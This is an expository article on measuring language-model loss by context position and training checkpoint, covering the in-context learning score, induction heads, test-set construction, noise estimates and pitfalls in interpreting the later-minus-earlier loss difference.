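# Language-model loss by context position and training step as a measure of capability

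## What the loss surface is and why people measure it

The loss surface of a language model is a table of its prediction errors, arranged by how much preceding text the model had for each prediction and how far its training had progressed. Researchers use it to see how much a model gains from reading more text, and when in training that gain appeared.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, using the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and in English they average four to five characters. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

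Long before today's language models, Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of English passages to estimate how predictable the language is. He took the results to mean that extra context stops helping after roughly 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the experiment with language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. On ordinary web text, prediction was still improving at about 10,000 characters, though on poems the improvement seemed to level off.

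Token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and it is measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one in ten, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for a probability of one. Lower loss is better, and a drop of one nat means the model gave the correct token about 2.7 times the probability it did before.

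Each token loss has two coordinates. The context position, *i*, is how many tokens into the sequence the predicted token stands, so the model predicts token 500 from the 499 before it. The checkpoint, *s*, is a saved copy of the model after *s* training steps, or after a stated number of training tokens. To get one cell of the table, take *n* texts, run checkpoint *s* on all of them, and average the loss at position *i*:

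L(s, i) = (1/n) × the sum, over the n texts, of −ln p_s(token i | tokens 1 to i − 1)

Here p_s is the probability that checkpoint *s* assigns.

### Reading a small table

The numbers below are invented, but their sizes are realistic.

| Checkpoint (training tokens) | Position 5 | Position 50 | Position 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 billion | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 billion | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

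Each row shows how one checkpoint's loss changes as the context grows. The middle checkpoint's loss falls from 4.3 nats with only four tokens of context to 3.5 at position 50 and 3.1 at position 500. Each column shows how the loss at one position changes over training. At position 500, the loss falls from 4.5 to 3.1 to 2.6.

The 450 extra tokens of context between position 50 and position 500 lower the loss by only 0.1 nats in the first row, but by 0.4 nats in the second. Every loss in the third row is lower than in the second, but the difference between the two positions is again 0.4 nats.

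An ordinary loss curve averages each row over positions and plots the result against training step. The middle row averages 3.63. A model with a loss of 3.63 at every position would have the same point on the curve, even though it would get no benefit from its context. In practice, the average also mostly reflects late positions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the loss averaged over a 1,024-token context as its main measure, which gives the first 50 positions less than 5% of the weight.

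The loss *surface* is also different from the loss *landscape*, a more common term for loss as a function of the model's weights. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a loss for each token index, averages over the indices to get the ordinary loss, and then studies how that ordinary loss varies as the weights move around a checkpoint. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) focuses on the landscape. It shifts a trained model's weights in a random direction and finds a basin, a region inside which the model performs almost identically and outside which it rapidly loses its abilities. Measuring L(s, i) doesn't involve shifting the weights this way. A training run follows one path across the landscape, and the loss surface gives the model's loss at each context position for the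 checkpoints saved along that path.

### Where the idea came from

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, wrote a paper famous for its study of how loss depends on model size, data and computing power. An appendix shows the loss surface in two side-by-side plots. The first plots loss against position within the 1,024-token context, which corresponds to reading along a row of the surface. For a model of fixed size, the loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the position multiplied the loss by about the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues could not say whether this came from the statistics of language or from the way transformers (the standard design for language models) learn. They were interested in whether training on longer contexts would be worthwhile.

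The second plot follows one model's loss at different positions as training proceeds, which corresponds to reading down the columns. The model picked up short-range information early and, they wrote, "only learns longer-range correlations later in training". They said little more on the subject, and one model is weak evidence for a general rule. Scheibner and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves and tested on about 79,000 passages of web text. Loss at short context lengths quickly came close to its final value, while loss at long context lengths continued to improve much more slowly. They call the effect small but significant.

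Neither of Kaplan and colleagues' plots has training step on one axis and token position on the other. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, includes a heatmap that does. Its colours show how quickly loss falls as the context grows by a given percentage, rather than the loss itself. Mathematically, this is the derivative of loss with respect to the logarithm of position. At the start of training, loss largely stopped improving around token 50. Later in training, it kept improving well past that point, and the change was abrupt.

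Heatmaps are hard to compare across dozens of models, so Olsson and colleagues also summarized each checkpoint with one number, the difference between the average loss at token 500 and the average loss at token 50. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. Token 500 is near the end of their 512-token test passages, and the first 50 tokens are usually enough to establish basic facts such as the text's language and document type. The number is closely related to the heatmap, because adding up the slope between positions 50 and 500 on the logarithmic scale gives the same difference.

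They named this number the in-context learning score, and its sign has caused some confusion. The formal definition is the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, so a more negative score is better, but the same paper later describes the subtraction in the opposite order. Hoogland and colleagues plot the first version, so the score drops when the ability appears. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, subtract the late loss from the early one, so that higher is better, and propose a plainer name, the token-loss difference. In the invented table, this difference is 0.1 for the first checkpoint and 0.4 for the other two.

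### Two meanings of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt wanted a new name because "in-context learning" already meant something else to most people. In both senses, the model uses information in the context to improve its predictions without changing its weights, but the two senses differ in what counts as improvement.

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which the 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 made famous. For example, a prompt might pair "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then end with "goodbye", and the model has to infer that the task is translation into French. These researchers measure accuracy, as when Yin and Steinhardt give a model ten worked examples of a task followed by a new input, and count how often its output is right.

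Kaplan's appendix, the older of Olsson and colleagues' two predecessors on this point, uses no set task. The model reads ordinary text, and any fall in loss at later positions counts, whatever the cause. The loss may fall because the context shows which language the document is in, who "she" refers to, or that a certain surname keeps coming up. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) defend this broad usage in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They argue that any kind of sequence in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions calls for some sort of in-context learning, and that few-shot learning is a fairly narrow part of it.

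Olsson and colleagues describe few-shot learning as the micro view and falling loss as the macro view, and say that the two correlate on average. That may be true, but they can still differ in particular cases. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling certain parts of a model could damage one and largely spare the other. A high token-loss difference is therefore not automatically evidence of few-shot ability.

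Induction heads come up in nearly every discussion of the subject. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that carry information forward from some of the earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again, a pattern usually written [A][B]…[A]→[B]. Olsson and colleagues illustrated this with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" [A] comes before "Dursley" [B]. The next time the model reaches "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". This prediction is usually right, but it is wrong when "Mrs Potter" first appears.

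The trick takes two attention heads in different layers. The first labels each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Dursley" is labeled as following "Mrs". The second, called the induction head, attends to a token whose label matches the current token and copies it into the prediction. A one-layer model cannot chain these steps, and Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in standard one-layer models. They identified the heads in deeper models using repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English could not help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's probability.

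A token later in a document is more likely to resemble something that has already appeared, so working induction heads should lower a model's loss most at late positions. It is harder to say how much of the total reduction they explain. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that these heads appear very early in training in models of any size with at least two layers and several heads per layer, but that it was still unclear when and why they form on natural text.

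### Why anyone wants such a measure

The first advantage of measuring loss by position is that nobody has to think of an ability to test in advance or design a format for testing it, as they would for a benchmark. The measurement needs only text, and it reflects any use of context that makes the text more predictable. The drawback, as Olsson and colleagues say, is that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A user who sees the loss change has to look elsewhere to find out which behaviour changed.

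Loss is also continuous, which matters when looking for sudden changes. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if all five are right. As the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of full credit rises from 3% to 59%, which can look like the sudden appearance of a new ability on a graph. The loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.11. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept for some cases the argument that reported jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. But researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, so this argument cannot explain every jump. All-or-nothing scoring does not cause jumps in the token-loss difference.

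Splitting up the loss also reveals changes that the average hides. A model may acquire many abilities suddenly but at different times, so that its average loss still declines smoothly. Barez and colleagues give the score of Olsson and colleagues as their leading example of a measure aimed at one ability. Most of the loss at any position reflects the model's general competence. The score subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, which is meant to cancel that part and leave the gain from context, though it may not cancel completely.

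The remaining reason to measure the loss surface is safety. Olsson and colleagues argue that in-context learning matters for safety partly because a model that adapts to its context can behave differently after 10,000 tokens than after ten, with no change to its weights. Testing a finished model once may therefore not be enough to trust it. They add that the concern applies even if the model learns nothing new at run time and only locates a behaviour it already had, since that behaviour could still be unexpected or unwanted. They also note that the change they observed was abrupt, and that sudden changes in behaviour leave researchers and society less time to prepare. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that if an ability can appear within a short stretch of training, tests on a half-trained model are a poor guide to the finished one.

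A related but more speculative fear is mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that contains its own optimizer, a process that searches for good solutions by some internal standard. In-context learning seemed a natural place to look for one, since it is a kind of learning that happens without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues discuss the idea briefly. Their results suggested that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning, at least in small models, and they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers". This is weak reassurance about large models, because they could run their strongest test, removing heads one at a time, only on small ones.

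*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) hypothesizes that next-token training teaches a model to run a procedure like gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, within its own computation, where it fits a small temporary model to the current sequence. The paper proves that simplified, linear transformers can do this for one class of problem. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) derives a condition under which training a one-layer linear transformer produces such a procedure. It also shows that without the condition the result is in general not plain gradient descent, and it leaves open whether any of this holds for more complex models. This benign, curve-fitting kind of optimizer is very different from one with aims of its own. Measuring the loss surface could not distinguish either kind from an induction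 head, because all three could lower the loss at late positions.

The same difficulty comes up in more ordinary cases. In the invented table, the checkpoints at 10 billion and 100 billion tokens have the same token-loss difference. One reader could take that to mean that the model stopped getting better at using its context with nine-tenths of training still to go. Another could answer that the later checkpoint predicts better at every position, and that reducing an already low loss by another 0.4 nats may well be harder than reducing a higher one by the same amount. Both have read the numbers correctly, but they disagree about whether the model got better at using its context.

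## How to measure loss at each context position and checkpoint

Running saved checkpoints on a few thousand documents is easy, but choosing the documents is harder. A poor choice can make loss fall with position, or hide a fall, regardless of what the model can do.

### From documents to a table

The method has changed little since Olsson and colleagues used it in 2022. Researchers choose text that the model did not see in training, keep only documents at least as long as the context of interest, run every checkpoint on the same documents, and average the loss at each position.

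To measure loss at each position, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, took 10,000 long documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They kept only those with at least C + 1 tokens, where C is the model's context length (2,048 or 4,096 tokens), and cut each to exactly C + 1 tokens. The first token has nothing before it, so C + 1 tokens give C predictions. Prediction 500 therefore has 500 tokens before it rather than 499, which matters only for reproducing a curve exactly.

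Because of the length rule, the average loss at every position covers the same documents. Without it, the average at position 50 would include many short pages, such as product listings and forum posts, that end before position 500. Part of the difference in loss between the two positions would then come from comparing different kinds of writing.

Measuring loss at every position takes little computation because a transformer predicts every token of a document in a single forward pass. Olsson and colleagues used 10,000 passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 million predictions per checkpoint. For a small model trained on 10 billion tokens, scoring 200 checkpoints this way means processing about 1 billion tokens. Scoring a token takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so the full set of measurements takes about 3% of the computation used for training.

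They also used the same passages for every checkpoint and every model, and saved the loss on each token rather than only the averages. Both practices are worth copying. Evaluating two checkpoints on the same text lets you compare them token by token, which removes most of the noise. Saving the individual losses takes only about 20 megabytes per checkpoint and lets you try different windows or drop suspicious documents later without running the models again.

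### Single positions, windows and bins

Kapl and colleagues average the loss over positions 40–60 and 490–510, 21 positions in each window, instead of using positions 50 and 500 alone. This smooths out spikes at single positions. The loss drifts a little between positions 40 and 60, but the drift on either side of 50 nearly cancels. They also report the two averages separately, since the difference between them can grow either when late predictions improve or when early ones get worse.

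A plot of the whole curve needs more than two windows. Kapl and colleagues divide the context into twelve bins whose upper limits double: 1–2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on, up to 2,049–4,096. These bins suit a curve that falls by a similar amount each time the context doubles, and they put the most tokens in the late bins, where loss changes least from one position to the next. But the last bin covers half the context, so a model whose loss stops falling after position 3,000 would be hard to distinguish from one whose loss keeps falling.

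Windows of equal width keep that detail. Lin, He and colleagues (*Forgetting Transformer*, 2025) smoothed their curves with a 101-token moving average on test sequences of 65,536 tokens. That width suits position 10,000 but not position 50, where the window would average nearly all positions from the start of the text to 100.

An average of several doubling bins gives the first two tokens as much weight as the last 2,048, so it is not the model's average loss. Kapl and colleagues therefore calculate the overall average from the individual positions.

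Some papers instead plot the average loss over all positions up to a given one, often converted to perplexity, the exponential of average loss. Lin and colleagues warn that the slope of such a curve is misleading. Suppose a model averages 2.7 nats over its first 5,000 tokens and then stays flat at 2.5 nats. Its cumulative average is 2.6 at position 10,000 and 2.55 at position 20,000, so its perplexity falls from 14.9 to 13.5 to 12.8. Perplexity keeps falling only because the high-loss early tokens make up a smaller share of the average, but the curve makes the model appear to benefit from 20,000 tokens of context. Plotting the loss at each position would show that it is flat after the first 5,000 tokens.

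### Which checkpoints to save

Loss changes fastest at the start of training, which favors spacing checkpoints logarithmically, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Even spacing is better for catching an abrupt change whose timing is unknown. Olsson and colleagues used both kinds of spacing. They saved their small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. These models' use of context improved suddenly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so about 50 checkpoints fell within that period.

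Olsson and colleagues saved their larger models at powers of two, which gave only 14 or 15 checkpoints. One was at 2.15 billion tokens, and for most of these models the next was at about 4.3 billion, so only one checkpoint fell within the period of interest. With one checkpoint on either side of a change, a reader cannot tell whether it was abrupt or gradual, and they acknowledge that this makes the shape of the large models' curves harder to judge.

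Saving the first checkpoint too late is an even worse problem. In *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?*, Stella Biderman, posting as BlancheMinerva, described how this happened with GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. Its loss curve lacked the early bends in OpenAI's well-known plot because she had logged her first value at step 300, which had seemed early enough. But each step covered 3.1 million tokens, so the model had already read nearly a billion. Both bends in OpenAI's plot come before that point, in the first 0.25% of her training run. When this happens on a loss surface, the token-loss difference in the first row is already close to its final value, so that row can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly.

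A good compromise is to save checkpoints at powers of two for the first thousand steps or so and at even intervals afterwards, with extra ones wherever something happens in a small trial run. When models use different batch sizes, it helps to count tokens rather than steps. Kapl and colleagues compare two models during training only at steps where both have a checkpoint, without interpolating between them.

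The training schedule can itself affect the loss. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, towards the end of training, and this tends to reduce the loss. In Kapl and colleagues' largest models, the learning rate began to fall at step 36,040 of 42,400, and the training data changed to a mixture with more mathematics and code at the same step. Either change could produce a bend in the surface there, even if the model gained no new ability. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) decided that they could not reliably measure how disagreement between models changed over training in public model families, partly because the learning rate kept changing between checkpoints.

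### When late tokens are simply easier

The main confound in comparing loss across context positions is that the tokens differ as well as the amount of preceding text. The tokens at position 500 may be easier or harder for any model to predict than those at position 50.

Pictures give the clearest example. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict images one colour value at a time, row by row from the top-left corner. A 32 × 32 pixel image is a sequence of 3,072 tokens. The loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre, even though a pixel in the middle has almost 1,600 tokens before it, far more than the easier pixels above it. If only context mattered, the loss would have fallen steadily towards the bottom-right corner. The centre is presumably harder because photographers put their subjects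 there, and a face is harder to predict than the sky. A late-minus-early score on such data would mostly measure how people compose photographs.

Henighan and colleagues found no such pattern in language or, frame by frame, in video. In both, the loss followed a power law plus a constant, which they attributed to the data being naturally sequential. But documents have a layout too. A news page may open with a headline, a date and menu items, a program may open with imports, and a scientific paper may end with references. Part of the fall in loss can come from this layout even when the loss falls smoothly.

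The two effects can be separated on paper. For one checkpoint, let c(i, k) be the average loss on the tokens at position i of the documents when the model sees only the k tokens just before them. Then

L(50) − L(500) = [c(50, 49) − c(500, 49)] + [c(500, 49) − c(500, 499)]

The first bracket measures how much the tokens at the two positions differ in difficulty when given the same amount of context. The second measures how much the extra 450 tokens of context change the loss on the later tokens. Suppose the loss is 3.5 nats at position 50 and 3.1 at position 500, and that the tokens at position 500 would have a loss of 3.4 with only 49 tokens of context. Then 0.1 of the 0.4-nat difference comes from easier text and 0.3 from the extra context.

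#### Rolling the text

One remedy is to make the first bracket zero on average. LongCrawl64, a dataset Buckman released in 2024, does this by randomly rolling each document, which means starting at a random point, reading to the end, and then wrapping around to the beginning. Every position is then equally likely to hold any part of a document. According to *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025), the dataset has 6,661,465 documents of 65,536 tokens each, all from web pages.

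Lin and colleagues explain why this lets them infer context use from the slope of the loss curve. In rolled text, predicting the 100th token from only the 90 before it is on average about as hard as predicting the 90th from everything before it. If the loss is lower at position 100 than at position 90, the ten most distant tokens must have helped. If the loss is the same, they didn't help, either because they held nothing useful or because the model could not use it, and the curve doesn't show which. A rise in loss points to a fault in the model, because in rolled text extra context can never make an ideal predictor worse on average.

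Rolling leaves a seam in each sequence where the end of the document runs into its beginning, although in LongCrawl64 the seam falls within the first 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. A more important drawback is that almost every sequence starts mid-document, often mid-sentence, unlike a complete article that someone might give a model. Lin and colleagues trained and tested their models on LongCrawl64, so the models had seen such openings in training.

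Models differ in how often their training sequences start at the beginning of a document. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher, explains that if documents were cropped at uniformly random points, the model would almost never see a document's first token. Gopher's developers therefore let the random starting point fall before the beginning of the document, and in those cases started the crop at the first token.

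Rolling may also be unnecessary. Lin and colleagues suggest that difficulty could be fairly uniform in ordinary documents when the amount of context is equal. Anyone can check this on their own text by measuring the first bracket.

#### Keeping the target fixed

A stronger design measures the second bracket directly by keeping the target token fixed and varying how much of the preceding text the model sees. The token's difficulty cannot explain any change in loss, because the token is always the same.

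In *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, Sun and Cai (2026) record the log probability a model gives each token in a text with one token of context, then two, then three, up to everything before it. They call the result a likelihood array. The array for a text of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 entries, so a 512-token text has 130,816. The ordinary curve of loss by context position uses only the 511 entries with full context.

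Sun and Cai also calculate a context contrast, which is the log probability of a token given its context minus its log probability given only a marker for the start of the text. Suppose a rare surname has a probability of 0.001 without context and 0.2 with it, while "the" goes from 0.05 to 0.2. Both end with a loss of 1.6 nats, but context lowered the loss by 5.3 nats for the surname and only 1.4 for "the". They say the contrast removes part of a token's baseline difficulty. They built the arrays to detect training data and AI-written text, using one fixed model at a time. The same measurement works equally well on a series of checkpoints.

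The drawback is that filling the array for 512 tokens takes 511 runs, one from each starting point, while the ordinary curve takes one. A version with fewer runs picks a block of target tokens late in each document and scores it with a handful of context lengths. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues similarly used fixed targets, with contexts of up to 32,768 tokens, to measure how much pairs of models from the Qwen family disagree.

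To shorten the context, it is safer to delete the early text and let the remaining tokens start from position 1 than to keep the whole document in place and mask the early part so that the model cannot attend to it. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers that did not occur in training. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that, in a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of context, masking irrelevant filler text raised the loss by 1.20 nats and cut accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did no harm. The penalty was much smaller on one small model, at 0.1 to 0.4 nats, but that is still as large as the effects a loss surface is supposed to show.

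### How much noise to expect

Loss varies widely from token to token. It may be close to zero on the second half of a common word and more than 10 nats on an unexpected name. If the standard deviation is 3 nats, which is plausible, then the average loss at one position over 10,000 documents has a standard error of 3/√10,000, or 0.03 nats. The difference between the averages at two independent positions has a standard error of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042 nats.

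That is enough to detect a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats, which is more than nine standard errors from zero, but not enough to tell whether one model's difference is 0.02 nats larger than another's. If we evaluate each model on a different set of documents, the gap between their token-loss differences has a standard error of 0.06 nats, three times the 0.02-nat gap. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 nats only by adding documents would take 360,000 documents per model.

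Using the same documents for both models is far more effective, because a token with high loss under one model usually has high loss under the other. If their losses have a correlation of 0.95 across tokens, the standard deviation of the gap between them on a single token is 0.95 nats instead of 4.2. Averaging over windows of 21 positions reduces the noise further, but by less than averaging 21 independent tokens would, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document. The last row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.05 between positions within a window, so 21 positions reduce the noise about as much as 10 independent ones.

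| Quantity, with 10,000 documents | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|
| Loss at one position | 0.030 |
| Token-loss difference of one model | 0.042 |
| Gap between two models' differences, separate documents | 0.060 |
| Same gap, same documents | 0.013 |
| Same gap, same documents, 21-position windows | 0.004 |

The correlations here are assumed, but in practice you can estimate error bands without assuming them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do this for some of their measurements by repeatedly resampling their test passages and recalculating the result. The same method works here if you resample whole documents. Resampling individual tokens would treat neighbouring tokens as independent and make the bands too narrow.

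None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end up with slightly different surfaces, and the size of that difference can't be estimated by adding more test text. Kapl and colleagues trained one language model per design and size, and they state that their error bands do not estimate variation between training runs. A gap of 0.02 nats could far exceed the measurement error and still disappear if someone trained both models again.

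### Faults in the text and how they show

Packed documents can make a model look as if it cannot use long contexts. *Scaling Language Models* describes how Gopher's developers joined ten pieces end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, because most training documents were shorter than the model's 2,048-token sequences. Packing is reasonable for training because it avoids wasting computation on padding, but it produces bad test data because a token at position 500 may be the tenth token of a new document. If documents averaged 700 tokens and the boundaries fell at random, about half of all sequences would contain a boundary before position 500. The loss curve then flattens early or even turns upwards. Plotting loss against the distance from the last boundary should reveal the hidden improvement. Kapl and colleagues avoid the problem by putting only one document in each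 run.

Keeping only long documents has the opposite effect. *Scaling Long Context Training Data by Long-Distance Referrals* reports that longer documents have a higher density of references to distant parts of the text. A test set that requires at least 4,096 tokens per document is therefore likely to show a larger benefit from context than ordinary web pages. To check this, one can compute the loss at the first 500 positions twice, once for all documents with at least 512 tokens and once for those with at least 4,096. If the two curves differ, the length rule is affecting the result. The rule is still worth keeping, but the result then applies to long documents, not to text in general, and curves from test sets with different minimum lengths should not share a plot.

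Models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can't be compared directly by token position or by loss per token. Suppose one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another five. Position 500 is then about 2,000 characters into the text for the first model and 2,500 for the second. A loss of 2.6 nats per token is 0.65 nats per character for the first and 0.52 for the second, so two models with identical curves would not be equally good. A tokenizer difference usually shows up as a roughly constant ratio between the curves at every position. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report loss in nats per byte (in plain English text, one byte is one character) when comparing public models on the same passages. For a loss surface, position also has to be converted from tokens to bytes. Kapl and colleagues use a different tokenizer for their largest models than for their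 smaller ones, and compare designs only within each size.

Contamination, meaning test text that was also in the training data, is the hardest fault to detect because it can look exactly like good use of context. If the model has memorized a passage, the first 50 tokens may be too little text to distinguish it from similar passages, but after 500 the model can reproduce the rest. The early loss stays ordinary while the late loss drops sharply, so the token-loss difference grows. A small group of documents with almost no loss at late positions is a warning sign. Contamination can also distort the columns of the table. If the model was trained on a document at step 20,000, the checkpoint from step 30,000 has been trained on it but the one from step 10,000 has not, so some of the improvement between them may be memorization.

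Sun and Cai's results suggest that training on a text substantially changes these patterns. When they compared a text from a model's training data with one from outside it, their method ranked the pair correctly 91% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The best protection is to use text written after training ended. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used web pages from an August 2026 crawl for this reason, and repeated their measurements on pages from 2019. But new pages can quote or repost old ones, and language models may have written a growing share of them. Sun and Cai could tell AI-written text from human text even more reliably than they could detect training data, so a test set with a lot of AI-written text may well produce a differently shaped loss curve.

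## What later-minus-earlier loss measures

The token-loss difference, G = L(50) − L(500), only partly measures how well a model uses its context. Its value also depends on the text, and it can rise when a model gets worse, if loss increases more at token 50 than at token 500.

### Unpredictable text and imperfect predictions

Suppose that after some passage the next word is "tea" with probability 0.7 and "coffee" with probability 0.3. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 nats, because the passage doesn't fully determine the next word. This is the lowest possible average loss, and it equals the entropy of the next token given its context. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats, which is 0.08 nats above the minimum.

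The same split holds on average at every position. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use it as the starting point of their theory:

L(i) = H(i) + K(i)

H(i) is the average entropy of token i given all the tokens before it, and it depends only on the text. K(i) is the model's excess loss, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. It is zero for a perfect predictor and positive for any other. Subtracting the late position from the early one gives

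G = [H(50) − H(500)] + [K(50) − K(500)]

The entropy gap, in the first bracket, would be the same for every model tested on the same text, so only the gap in excess loss depends on the model.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, so the two brackets can't be measured separately. A model's loss gives an upper bound on the entropy at each position, which is how Scheibner and colleagues could use language models to study English. But the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference in entropy. If the excess loss is 0.3 nats at position 50 and 0.1 at position 500, G overstates the entropy gap by 0.2 nats. If those values are swapped, G understates the gap by 0.2 nats.

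At short range the excess loss may be small. Cagnetta and colleagues trained separate models on increasing amounts of text and found that the losses at early positions settled towards a limiting curve. Several transformer designs, Mamba (which is not a transformer) and a model based on counting word sequences all gave much the same curve, which is good evidence that the limit is a property of the text rather than of the model. But the losses had settled only for the first few tens of tokens, far short of position 500.

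Excess loss may grow with position, because a longer context gives the model more to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that, for a collection of simple synthetic stories, a model needs about 58 times as much training text to start benefiting from tokens ten times further back. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, found a related effect when they trained small models on between 200 and 750 million tokens of web text. For each amount of data, validation loss was lowest at a particular context length and rose when they trained with longer contexts. The best length increased with the amount of data. Their evidence is indirect, because they varied the length of the training context, not the position within one model's context. If excess loss grows with position, G understates how much the distant text could have helped.

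But training on long contexts can hurt early predictions. Kaplan and colleagues found that even modestly sized models trained on eight-token contexts could predict very early tokens better than their largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts. They attribute this to the short-context models using all their capacity on those tokens. The effect may be much weaker by position 50, but it pushes G in the opposite direction.

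### What distant context adds

The entropy gap has a simple meaning when the text is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every position, as they are in rolled text. Token 50 is then as hard to predict from 49 tokens of context as token 500 is, so both terms can refer to the same token:

H(50) − H(500) = H(token 500 | tokens 451–499) − H(token 500 | tokens 1–499)

The right-hand side is the information that tokens 1–450 carry about token 500 beyond what the nearest 49 tokens give. This is a conditional mutual information, so it can't be negative.

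The entropy gap measures only what distant text adds once the nearby text is known. An early mention of chess adds little if the last 49 tokens are about a bishop and a rook, because those tokens already reveal the subject, so the gap leaves out this redundant information. Other distant text helps only in combination with nearby text. An early "Mrs Dursley" barely helps predict a later token chosen at random, but it helps a lot if the token just before is "Mrs", and the gap includes this information.

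G also leaves out what the nearest tokens contribute, which is usually more than distant tokens do. In the middle row of the invented table, loss falls by 0.8 nats between positions 5 and 50 but by only 0.4 nats between positions 50 and 500. A model could therefore use its context very well and still have a small G if most of the information it needs is in nearby tokens.

In ordinary, unrolled documents, the entropy gap also includes any difference in difficulty between early and late tokens.

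### What a change between checkpoints means

Comparing two checkpoints on the same text removes the entropy altogether. H(50) and H(500) are the same for both, so they cancel. If checkpoint 2 comes after checkpoint 1, what remains is

G₂ − G₁ = [L₁(500) − L₂(500)] − [L₁(50) − L₂(50)]

The change in G is the improvement at the late position minus the improvement at the early position. Economists call this a difference in differences. Kapl and colleagues use the same formula to compare two models, with an ordinary transformer in place of checkpoint 1.

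In the invented table, G rises by 0.3 between the first two checkpoints because the loss falls by 1.1 nats at position 50 and by 1.4 at position 500. G then stays the same because the loss falls by 0.5 at both positions. In that later period, the model may have learned only general knowledge that helps equally at both positions. Or it may have got better at using distant text while its growing knowledge made some of that text unnecessary, and the two effects cancelled out. For example, a model that already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia gains less from an earlier sentence saying so.

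Although the entropy cancels, the two positions can still hold different kinds of text, and the subtraction doesn't remove differences in what the model can learn at each. Suppose the test documents are scientific papers and the late position often falls in the reference list. When the model learns to format citations, its loss will fall more at the late position and G will rise, even if the model needs only the last few tokens to format a citation.

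### How a worse model can score higher

Here are three invented models, tested on the same text.

| Model | Loss at 50 | Loss at 500 | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 2.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 3.20 | 2.65 | 0.55 |

A and B have the same score, but B's loss is 0.6 nats lower at both positions, so B typically gives the correct token about 1.8 times the probability that A does. C has the highest score but the worst predictions. It scores higher than A only because its loss is 0.20 nats above A's at position 50 and 0.05 nats above at position 500.

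Suppose the entropy of the text is 2.2 nats at position 50 and 1.8 at position 500. A perfect predictor would have a G of 0.40, the difference between the two entropies. C has a higher G, 0.55, because the longer context also reduces its excess loss, from 1.00 nat to 0.85. A higher G is therefore not always better, even in principle.

Reporting the drop in loss as a percentage doesn't solve the problem. B's loss falls by 17% between the two positions and A's by 13%, so the percentage ranks B above A, but it doesn't distinguish B from C, whose loss also falls by 17%. The only safe practice is to report G together with the loss at one of the two positions.

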